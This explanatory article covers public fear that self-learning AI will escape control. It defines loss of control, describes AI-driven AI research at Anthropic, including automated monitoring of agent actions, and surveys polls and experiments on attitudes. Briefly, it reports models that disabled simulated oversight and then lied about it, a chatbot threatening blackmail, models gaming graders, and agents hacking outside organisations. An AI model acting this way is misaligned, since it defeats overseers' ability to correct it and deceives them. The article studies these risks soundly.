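# Public fear that self-learning machines will escape control and cannot be undone

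## What it means for a learning machine to escape control

People who fear that self-learning machines will escape control expect humans to lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) that learns and acts on its own. They also expect that nobody will be accountable for what the machines do, and that nobody will be able to reverse the change. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler played with it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and robots revolt in Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, traces the concern through founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, and says that recent gains in AI capabilities have revived it.

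A self-learning system changes its behaviour through experience, without people choosing each thing it learns. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts, or chooses its steps and goals, without a person directing it. A system can have one without the other, as with a spam filter that keeps learning but only sorts mail, or a thermostat that controls a building's heating unattended for twenty years without learning anything. People fear machines that combine the two. AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps and use other software along the way, combine them, though less directly than the phrase "self-learning machine" suggests.

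### How present systems learn

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a neural network rather than a list of rules that a programmer wrote for each question. The network consists of layers of small processing units, and every connection between them has a number called a weight. What the network learns is stored in these weights. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the network, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

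People choose the examples and the reward used to train a network, but the network can learn a different goal from the one they intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues recount, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that lay in the same place in every level of a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing the people who graded them but no better at giving correct answers. These cases are evidence against a reassurance that *Autonomy in AI Systems* (Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach, 2021) offered to a worried public. It said that AI systems are not free to decide otherwise because designers program their goals, but designers program a training procedure, and the system's goal results from that training.

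In most products, a model's weights stay fixed after release, so a user who corrects a chatbot does not immediately retrain it. The chatbot's behaviour can still change. Some products store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back in with the next question. Developers also connect models to search engines, databases and other tools, so the same weights produce different answers as the outside material changes. Occasionally, developers train the model further, partly on what users have told them, and release an update. To users, these changes all look much the same, as if the machine were learning by itself.

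A few systems, including some recommendation feeds and fraud filters, keep learning in use by adjusting their own numbers, or parameters, as new clicks or payments come in. Walsh and colleagues list this as one of several types of autonomy, defined as the degree to which a system updates its own parameters in response to its errors. They separate it from autonomy over data. For example, a program that analyses a shop's till receipts gets new figures every hour but does not look for new sources. Someone who asks whether a machine "learns on its own" may mean either type.

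### How far AI takes part in building AI

A machine could also learn, in a looser sense, by building its own successor, which developers call recursive self-improvement. Nobody has claimed to have achieved this, but some companies see it as the future of the field, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It has also added to concern about what such a system could do.

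Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on how close the industry has come to automating its own work of building AI. Its June 2026 article *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

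Choosing what to work on remains mostly a human job. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them on how much of the gap between a known floor and a known ceiling they closed. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% and designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. A test of research judgement, scored by a separate Claude model, gave mixed results. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64% of the time at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, but the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

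In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its research Claude performs. It uses a scale from the non-profit Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging* that Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic placed none of the work at AL5.

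The same release gives some idea of how supervision works at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Software screened every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, overrule or halt a system while it is in use. At Anthropic, that ability now depends heavily on other software to select what the person reviews.

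Anthropic reported all of these figures about itself, and it cautions against taking some of them at face value. It says the eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer since 2024 almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, and it warns against reading the 52-fold speedup as a speedup of real training. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

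METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an outside check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and staff from August to October. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on a benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's wider range, 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration comes from the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. Staff polls put individual gains at up to 12 times, but METR treated them as very weak evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence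 METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. They can say, though, that AI speeds up AI development at one leading company, probably by a good deal, with people still in charge of the process.

### What "loss of control" means to experts and to everyone else

Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, operate outside anyone's control, and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the vaguer phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording makes permanence, or something close to it, part of the definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its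 whole scheme for responding to such events on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

A learning machine can escape control only if three conditions hold at once. It must have abilities that could defeat human control, such as hiding its behaviour from monitors or copying itself to other computers. It must tend to use them that way. And people must have deployed it with enough access and permission to do harm. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they did. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless judged in February 2026 that current systems fell short of what loss of control would require. Experts disagree widely about the future risk. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch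 dangerous behaviour in time.

Part of the February judgement is out of date. It relied on the failure of agents at longer tasks, and it put the coding work they could do reliably at about half an hour of a programmer's time. Anthropic cites METR measurements of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. Those figures assume success in only half of attempts, so they are not directly comparable with the half hour, but agents can clearly handle longer tasks than before. The hacking incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, came later still.

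Other specialists set a lower threshold for loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be lasting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control by level, with corrective measures failing altogether only at the highest, Level 5, and expects it to emerge gradually. A practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the term "poorly defined to date", and on the loosest reading it includes a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that most of this literature never defines control itself. On its account, enough disruption could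 make people lose control without any machine gaining it.

People use "out of control" even more loosely in everyday speech. Walsh and colleagues describe the fear that a machine will "break free from human control over its learning and actions", which in conversation can mean that it acts unasked, that nobody understands it, or that nobody can switch it off. These problems don't always occur together. A program that acts unasked may still stop when told to, and an operator can shut down a large neural network even though nobody fully understands it. Bengio and colleagues mention an early version of a leading chatbot that produced the message "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you" for a user. Many people would say that chatbot was out of control, but by the expert definition it was malfunctioning, so long as the developer could still correct or withdraw it.

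The two senses also differ over whose control is at stake. Experts ask whether *anyone* still has control, while an ordinary person may care more about whether they or somebody they trust has it. A system that a distant company firmly controls can still be out of control in the ordinary person's sense. Bengio and colleagues set aside a related case, passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control themselves. Both senses share the term's core meaning, which is that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop a system.

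### Accountability, irreversibility and the path to rules

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a harm, answer for it and repair it. It can be missing even when control is intact, for instance when a bank and its software supplier each blame the other for a refused loan. It can also remain after control is lost, since the owner of an escaped dog can still be held responsible for the harm it does.

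A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take so much money, effort or time that nobody would. Irreversibility comes in several kinds. A developer who keeps a model's old weights can restore yesterday's version in an afternoon, but this does not by itself undo what the newer version did in the meantime or how far people came to depend on it.

Together, these ideas suggest a plausible chain of reactions, though each step can fail. A person pictures a machine that learns and acts by itself, feels threatened, sees nobody who would have to answer if things went wrong, believes the change would be permanent, and so wants rules. But someone may picture an autonomous machine and look forward to owning one. Someone who feels threatened may trust the manufacturer or the courts to put things right. Others may welcome a change because they think it is permanent. And people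 who have never thought about runaway machines may want rules simply because they distrust large companies.

Most of the evidence on these links comes from surveys and experiments. Researchers draw a probability sample at random from the population, so the answers represent the whole population within a margin of error they can calculate. A panel of online volunteers does not guarantee this. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages, such as two AI laws that differ in strictness, cost and enforcement. Because researchers vary these features at random, they can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. If the averages differ by half a point and the standard deviation is one point, *d* is 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2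 a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

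## How many people hold the fear, and what the survey questions measure

In September 2026, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% had little or no concern. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm.

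CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order of worries in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, carried out from 16 to 18 September. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. Since both groups were majorities, some people must have had both worries.

In the newest of the American polls, from October, fewer people were in the most frightened group. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate the risk of several possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

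The figure 73% appears in three of these autumn polls with different meanings. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Only the Quinnipiac figure is about human survival, and none of the three is strictly about loss of control.

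### Why 73% and 33% can both be true

A question about concern counts everyone who has at least some worry about a danger, while a forced choice counts each person only under the danger that worries them more. Someone who fears both runaway agents and criminals armed with AI, but fears the criminals slightly more, is therefore in Quinnipiac's 73% but not in its 33%.

Even if all of the 33% of American adults who chose autonomous agents as the greater danger were also among the 73% concerned about survival, that leaves at least 40% who were concerned about survival but did not choose the agents. They are more than half of all the people who were concerned. The share is probably higher, because some of those who chose the agents may have had little concern about either danger.

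The two questions also differ in subject. The survival question leaves open how AI would threaten survival, so a respondent may have been thinking of a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus. In that case the machine would stay under somebody's control. The question is also about what future systems *could* do, so a person who puts the chance of disaster at one in a hundred can reasonably say she is somewhat concerned.

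Stricter wording gives lower numbers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% said that humanity would likely go extinct because of AI. That is close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll and not far below the 38% who were very concerned in the Quinnipiac poll. The questions differ, and registered voters are not the whole adult population, but the polls suggest that about a third of Americans strongly fear for human survival and that roughly another third have a milder worry. It is harder to say how many of them picture a machine escaping control rather than a person misusing one, though the CBS result suggests that most people have at least some fear of the machine itself.

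### How the form of the question changes the answer

Two polls from the spring of 2026 measured concern about AI differently and produced very different figures. In March, 80% of 1,397 American adults told Quinnipiac that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard (2026). Between 31 March and 2 April, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to select all that applied. In that poll, 47% selected "concerned", 54% "cautious" and 38% "skeptical".

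Opinion can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, so even slightly worried people could report some concern. YouGov offered milder words beside "concerned", such as "cautious", which a slightly worried person may have chosen instead. YouGov also recruits its panel from volunteers, which might explain part of the gap, though probably not 33 points of it.

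A middle option has a similar effect. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned (9%), more concerned than excited (52%), or equally concerned and excited (37%). Without the third option, that 37% would have had to pick a side, and the headline result would have been quite different.

When pollsters ask about a whole list of dangers, human extinction comes out well below more familiar ones. The ABC poll shows this most clearly, since respondents judged each risk on the same scale. These are the shares who saw a "high risk" of each consequence, with the party figures where The Pulse of NH gives them:

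| Consequence of AI's growth | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

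The third row describes something close to passive loss of control, the gradual kind that Bengio and colleagues set aside. Nearly twice as many people see a high risk of this as of extinction.

Between 7 and 21 April 2026, Chapman University's annual survey of American fears asked 1,221 adults how afraid they were of many different things, and ranked them by the share who were afraid or very afraid. According to Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), AI harming the political process came third, at 51.9%, behind corrupt government officials (61.1%) and a new world war (58%). AI damaging the economy came seventh, at 49.7%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships also made the top 25. The highest-ranked AI fears are therefore about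 politics and the economy, both of which a machine could damage while working exactly as its owner intended.

People could call every item on either list frightening, so they didn't have to choose between them. The same is true of ratings of importance. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in an Associated Press-NORC poll in September, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These ratings cannot show which of the two goals people would give up first.

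Jain's poll limited voters to their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. On these rounded figures, only about one in thirteen of the voters who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. That is odd if they meant their answer about extinction literally. They may have thought of extinction as distant, or as something no election would affect, or they may not have held the belief very firmly.

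Open questions don't suggest a danger for people to agree with. When YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open-ended conversations with people in Britain, 32% of them brought up misuse of AI and online harms, such as fraud, deepfakes and abusive content, without being prompted. This supports the result of the forced-choice question in the Quinnipiac poll.

### Britain, Russia and beyond

British and American answers are similar when the questions are similar. YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults in December 2025, and 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them very concerned. But in a Censuswide survey of 2,000 British adults in the autumn of 2026, only 19% considered AI a "threat to humanity". TechRadar's *Brits still aren't comfortable handing over too much control to AI* also reports that 84% would give an AI agent moderate access to their lives at most,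 and that only 9% had no worries about AI. Many of the other 81% must therefore have had some worries. Many people are evidently concerned that AI could become a threat without considering it one now.

A single question about concern also does little to distinguish one danger from another. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK were worried about AI's economic effects in May 2026. That is almost the same share as for a threat to all humanity. Either people find the two about equally worrying, or they say they are "concerned" so readily that most dangers get about seven in ten.

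The most direct question about control comes from a Russian survey. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the research company Russian Field and the website Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI's further development could slip out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% thought the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified. These add up to 59%, although the article gives the total as more than 60%. Another 31% thought the fears exaggerated, and 10% could not say. The question is better than most of the others because it names loss of control and offers equally respectable answers to worried and sceptical respondents.

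The surveys asked different questions, so the lower figure for Russians (59, against 73 and 75 for Americans and Britons) does not show that they fear AI less. A Russian who was slightly worried but thought the public talk overblown would have answered "exaggerated", while the same person in Britain could have answered "somewhat concerned".

There is less evidence from outside the West. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and noted that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies, of which 28.3% dealt with the United States, 8.4% with China and 5.6% with India. People who are more positive about AI in general may still fear losing control of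 it, and may well expect both large benefits and large dangers.

### Who worries more

The most consistent difference between groups is that people who use AI worry less about it. In the Chapman survey, 46% of those who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, against 55% of those who never used it. In a March 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 47% of all Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but never used it themselves (YouGov, 2026). *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that British opinions of AI companies also differ far more by use of AI than by party or gender. Still, Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 48% of people who used AI every day were worried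 about it.

Frightened people may give up AI, which would leave the remaining users calmer on average even if familiarity with it had reassured nobody. In an Opinium poll for the radio station LBC in September 2026, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or cut down because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

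Knowledge of AI has a less consistent effect. Dreksler and colleagues found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can be more concerned about particular risks or uses. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70%. The share who believe AI does more harm than good also rose. Both findings could be right, since well-informed people may be calmer than others in any given year while the whole country grows more worried. The Rutgers survey also found a gap between what Americans know about AI and what they think they know.

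Polls differ on whether views of AI divide along party lines. CBS News found that views did not closely follow partisanship. But Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 64% of all adults said AI was developing too quickly in the AP-NORC poll, which questioned a probability sample of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. The ABC poll found a 16-point partisan gap on extinction.

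These gaps may reflect current politics more than lasting views of machines. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told the Rutgers researchers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans, while overall confidence had stayed about the same. A Republican president who favours fast AI development took office between the two surveys, which is a likely reason for the switch, though the surveys do not prove it.

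The survey results conflict most on age. In the Russian survey, the share who thought the fear of losing control was justified rose steadily with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60. But in the ABC poll, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In the March Quinnipiac poll, concern was about the same at every age.

Polls disagree about how age affects pessimism even on a narrow question such as job losses. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with the youngest adults the most pessimistic. In May, CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect job losses. Part of the difference between the Russian and American results may come from the subject of the questions, since "bad for society" covers work, school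 and friendships, where young people may feel they have more to lose. But no poll has asked Americans of different ages the Russian question, so this is a guess.

### Do pollsters create the opinions they report?

People who have never thought about runaway AI will usually still answer a pollster's question about it. The question gives them the idea, and being asked suggests that the danger is serious. If this objection is right, the 73% are largely people who agreed out of politeness that human extinction would be concerning. Slingshot Strategies, a consultancy, makes a related objection in *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), arguing that multiple-choice questions flatten people's concerns and contradictions. It recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults instead.

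The autumn polls lend the objection some support. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said a positive one, and the remaining half were unsure or did not answer. In the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so almost everyone took a side. The wording differed, so the comparison is rough, but perhaps as many as half of Americans take a side only when the poll requires one. Only 6% name AI as a top issue, which also suggests that most voters think little about it.

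Defenders of the polls reply that the answers change little when pollsters repeat their questions. Pew found that 50% of respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later, a difference that could be chance. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little between March and September, when it was 53%.

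Steady totals don't prove that people hold real opinions, because random answers would also produce them. If a thousand people answered by tossing a coin, about half would choose each side this year and next. But random answers would not produce a lopsided result. Pew also varies the order in which people see "excited" and "concerned", so those who pick the first answer should add about equally to both. Yet the concerned outnumber the excited by almost six to one.

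Agreement between different kinds of question is even better evidence. Human misuse came out above autonomous machines both in the Quinnipiac poll, which forced a choice, and in the CBS poll, which asked about each separately. A single leading question is unlikely to have caused that. Some people in the Opinium poll also reported changing their behaviour, which suggests that they take the warnings seriously. However, people often misjudge why they changed a habit, and the pollsters did not check whether respondents' behaviour had changed.

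The polls are therefore good evidence that most Americans lean towards worry, and that they worry more about people using AI than about AI alone. They are much weaker evidence for any exact percentage. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, and list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the research.

### The missing question about permanence

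None of the poll results above measures whether people think a loss of control could be undone. This is a large gap because irreversibility is central to the fear, and surveys include only a few related questions. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 59.4% that it would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". But people can often repair an unintended outcome. Crossing a boundary sounds more final, but the phrase may just as well express moral disapproval, for instance of experiments on embryos.

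The ABC question about people losing the ability to decide without AI comes closer to measuring fear of harm that can't be undone, since a lost skill can be slow to recover. But it doesn't cover whether people could recover the skill at all. Extinction is the only outcome in these polls that is irreversible by definition, so the answers can't show how much its permanence adds to the fear. A person who fears extinction may be thinking of the deaths.

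Academic research has done little to fill the gap. Biały and colleagues were surprised to find artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of thinking, almost absent from the empirical studies they reviewed. Most of those studies cover AI in general or particular uses such as medical diagnosis, where a hospital can switch off a program that performs badly. A simple survey experiment would help. Researchers could describe the same AI failure to everyone, tell a random half that engineers could reverse it within a week and the rest that nobody could ever reverse it, and compare how worried the two groups were.

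## How people picture a self-learning machine, and why its autonomy feels threatening

When Americans describe AI in their own words, few describe a machine that escapes control. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and give a reason. They recruited about 1,000 people a month in twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, and got 11,790 usable answers. The participants were online volunteers who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Software grouped the answers by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

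People most often compared AI to a tool such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Tools, search engines, computers and libraries together made up almost a third of the answers. Far fewer people compared AI to something that grows or needs training: a child (4%), an animal (2%), or a plant or other lifeform (2%). Another 8% compared it to a robot, sometimes the Terminator.

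The child is the closest of these metaphors to a self-learning machine. One participant wrote that AI "absorbs and learns from those around it" and can eventually do things on its own. Another compared AI to a tame wolf, which is "really cool but has potential to be dangerous". Cheng and colleagues scored the warmth of each answer by its similarity to lists of warm and cold words, and every common metaphor except the thief scored as warm on average. The method is crude for single answers, since it rated "It grinds my gears" as warm.

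Over the period, people's metaphors for AI became 34% more human-like on a measure used by Cheng and colleagues. They had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about AI better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a likelier sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants and children became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. Someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it explains things well, so the rise need not mean that more people believe AI has a mind.

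People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, so picturing a very powerful machine did not go with distrust. People who compared it to a thief trusted it less. These findings seem at odds with polls in which about three quarters of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but the pollsters asked what AI might one day do, while Cheng and colleagues asked how it works. A person can think of ChatGPT as a handy calculator and still worry about its successors. The metaphors were also collected only through August 2024, so they cannot reflect the spread of AI agents since then.

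### What people knew before ChatGPT

British respondents had expressed more anxiety several years earlier. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people online for *Scary Robots* and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which the researchers accepted as a plausible definition. A quarter mentioned robots. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety, although the question had not asked about feelings, and 36 people wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy".

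The researchers then presented eight short predictions, including that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Although this is a fairly mild description of an uprising, 45% were concerned about it and only 7% were excited. 30% rated its likelihood near the top of the scale and 16% near the bottom. Slightly more people, 51%, were concerned about an equally plain prediction that people would come to rely too much on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships.

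More people gave a plausible definition of AI than Cave and colleagues had expected, which makes it harder to blame such fears on ignorance. They also point out that someone can correctly define AI as a thinking computer and still hold extreme views about what one might do. The answers about robots may matter more, because a person who pictures AI as a robot is likely to worry about armed machines and may overlook a program that unfairly rejects loan applications.

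About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, which is a loss of control in the everyday sense. Some said that companies, scientists or the government would decide, and others said that technology advances whatever anyone does.

### What "learning" means to people who use AI

The researchers use the term *folk theory* for a person's informal explanation of a technology. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), such theories are often partial and unspoken, and researchers and policymakers hold them too, alongside their technical knowledge. The metaphors suggest at least two folk theories of machine learning, which are wrong in opposite directions.

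Some people think the machine learns nothing and simply looks up stored answers. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) reports what 162 students wrote, before and after a teaching exercise, about why language models produce wrong or strange text. Misconceptions, such as the belief that the model "searches the web", fell from 37 mentions to 10. Explanations that referred to the training data, such as its size, quality or bias, rose from 20 to 62. The students had evidently not thought much about training before the exercise. Their mistake is understandable, because many chatbots can now search the web.

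The child theory overstates how much chatbots learn, because most chatbots' weights stay fixed between updates. Someone who holds it will expect a chatbot to grow more capable with every conversation, and perhaps to outgrow its makers. The theory is less wrong about the long run, since each new version is more capable than the last.

Practical experience does not always correct these ideas. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logs of people using a chatbot for programming and found at least one possible misconception about how the tool works or what it can do in 450 of 754 conversations. Software had selected the 754 conversations because they looked suspicious, so the 60% figure can't be taken as the rate among programmers in general. The researchers also had to infer beliefs from what people typed.

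### Corion, an assistant that turns itself on

It is not clear from how people picture AI which feature of a machine frightens them. Stories about AI usually combine autonomy with sentience, the capacity to feel, so it is hard to tell which one people react to. To find out, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and describe the same machine to both, changing one feature. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) did this for autonomy and for sentience in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

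Pauketat and colleagues began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults. In the first, 124 people defined "autonomy" and "sentience", and connected autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control. In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fit each word. The core features of autonomy were free will, independence from others, self-control, making one's own choices and changing one's goals. Participants also linked free will to sentience, along with emotions and self-awareness, so they did not fully separate the two ideas. In the third, 150 people tried out the descriptions for the main experiments. The researchers do not report learning among the main features of autonomy.

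The experiments used a fictional "smart artificial assistant" called Corion, which does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In Experiment 1, 129 people read that Corion can turn itself on at any time and acts completely independently. In one example, a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, and Corion turns itself on, abandons its calculations to read about wind and heat, and keeps reading about the world for a long time. Another 125 people read about a Corion that cannot turn itself on and stays off until somebody needs a calculation. Both groups then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

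The descriptions worked: on a scale from 0 to 100, the first group rated Corion's autonomy at 75 on average and the second at 12. The first group also agreed more that AI in general may harm people, including future generations, though the effect was small (*d* = 0.28). If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the autonomous version would see more harm in AI than a randomly chosen reader of the other version about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. This difference appeared even though the participants had read only one page about one imaginary assistant and the questions were about all robots and AIs.

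Readers of the autonomous version were also more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, with effects of 0.44 and 0.33, both larger than the effect on perceived harm. Both groups read the story of the unfair boss, so it may have put everyone in a sympathetic mood, but it cannot explain a difference between the groups.

Experiment 2 varied only whether Corion could feel. Experiments 3 and 4 varied both autonomy and sentience, so each participant read about a Corion with one, both or neither. The table gives the effects on perceived harm and on support for bans on advanced AI. Pauketat and colleagues used a different statistic for Experiments 3 and 4, so the *d* values for those are approximate conversions.

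| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | higher (0.28) | no clear effect (0.12) | not varied | not varied |
| 2 | 256 | not varied | not varied | higher (0.32) | higher (0.30) |
| 3 | 741 | higher (about 0.24) | no clear effect | no clear effect | lower (about 0.15) |
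| 4 | 1,451 | higher (about 0.11) | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Autonomy raised perceived harm in every experiment, but by less in the largest than in the smallest. The first estimate was probably somewhat too high by chance, and 0.11 is a very small effect. Experiment 4 also dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, which might have weakened the reaction.

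Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm when the description left its autonomy open, as in Experiment 2, but had no clear effect when the description specified its autonomy. In Experiment 2, people who read that Corion had feelings also assumed that it was much more autonomous (*d* = 1.64). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentience had seemed threatening partly because it implied autonomy. They also offer a simpler explanation for the change in results, which is that ChatGPT appeared between the experiments and the news about AI had changed by then.

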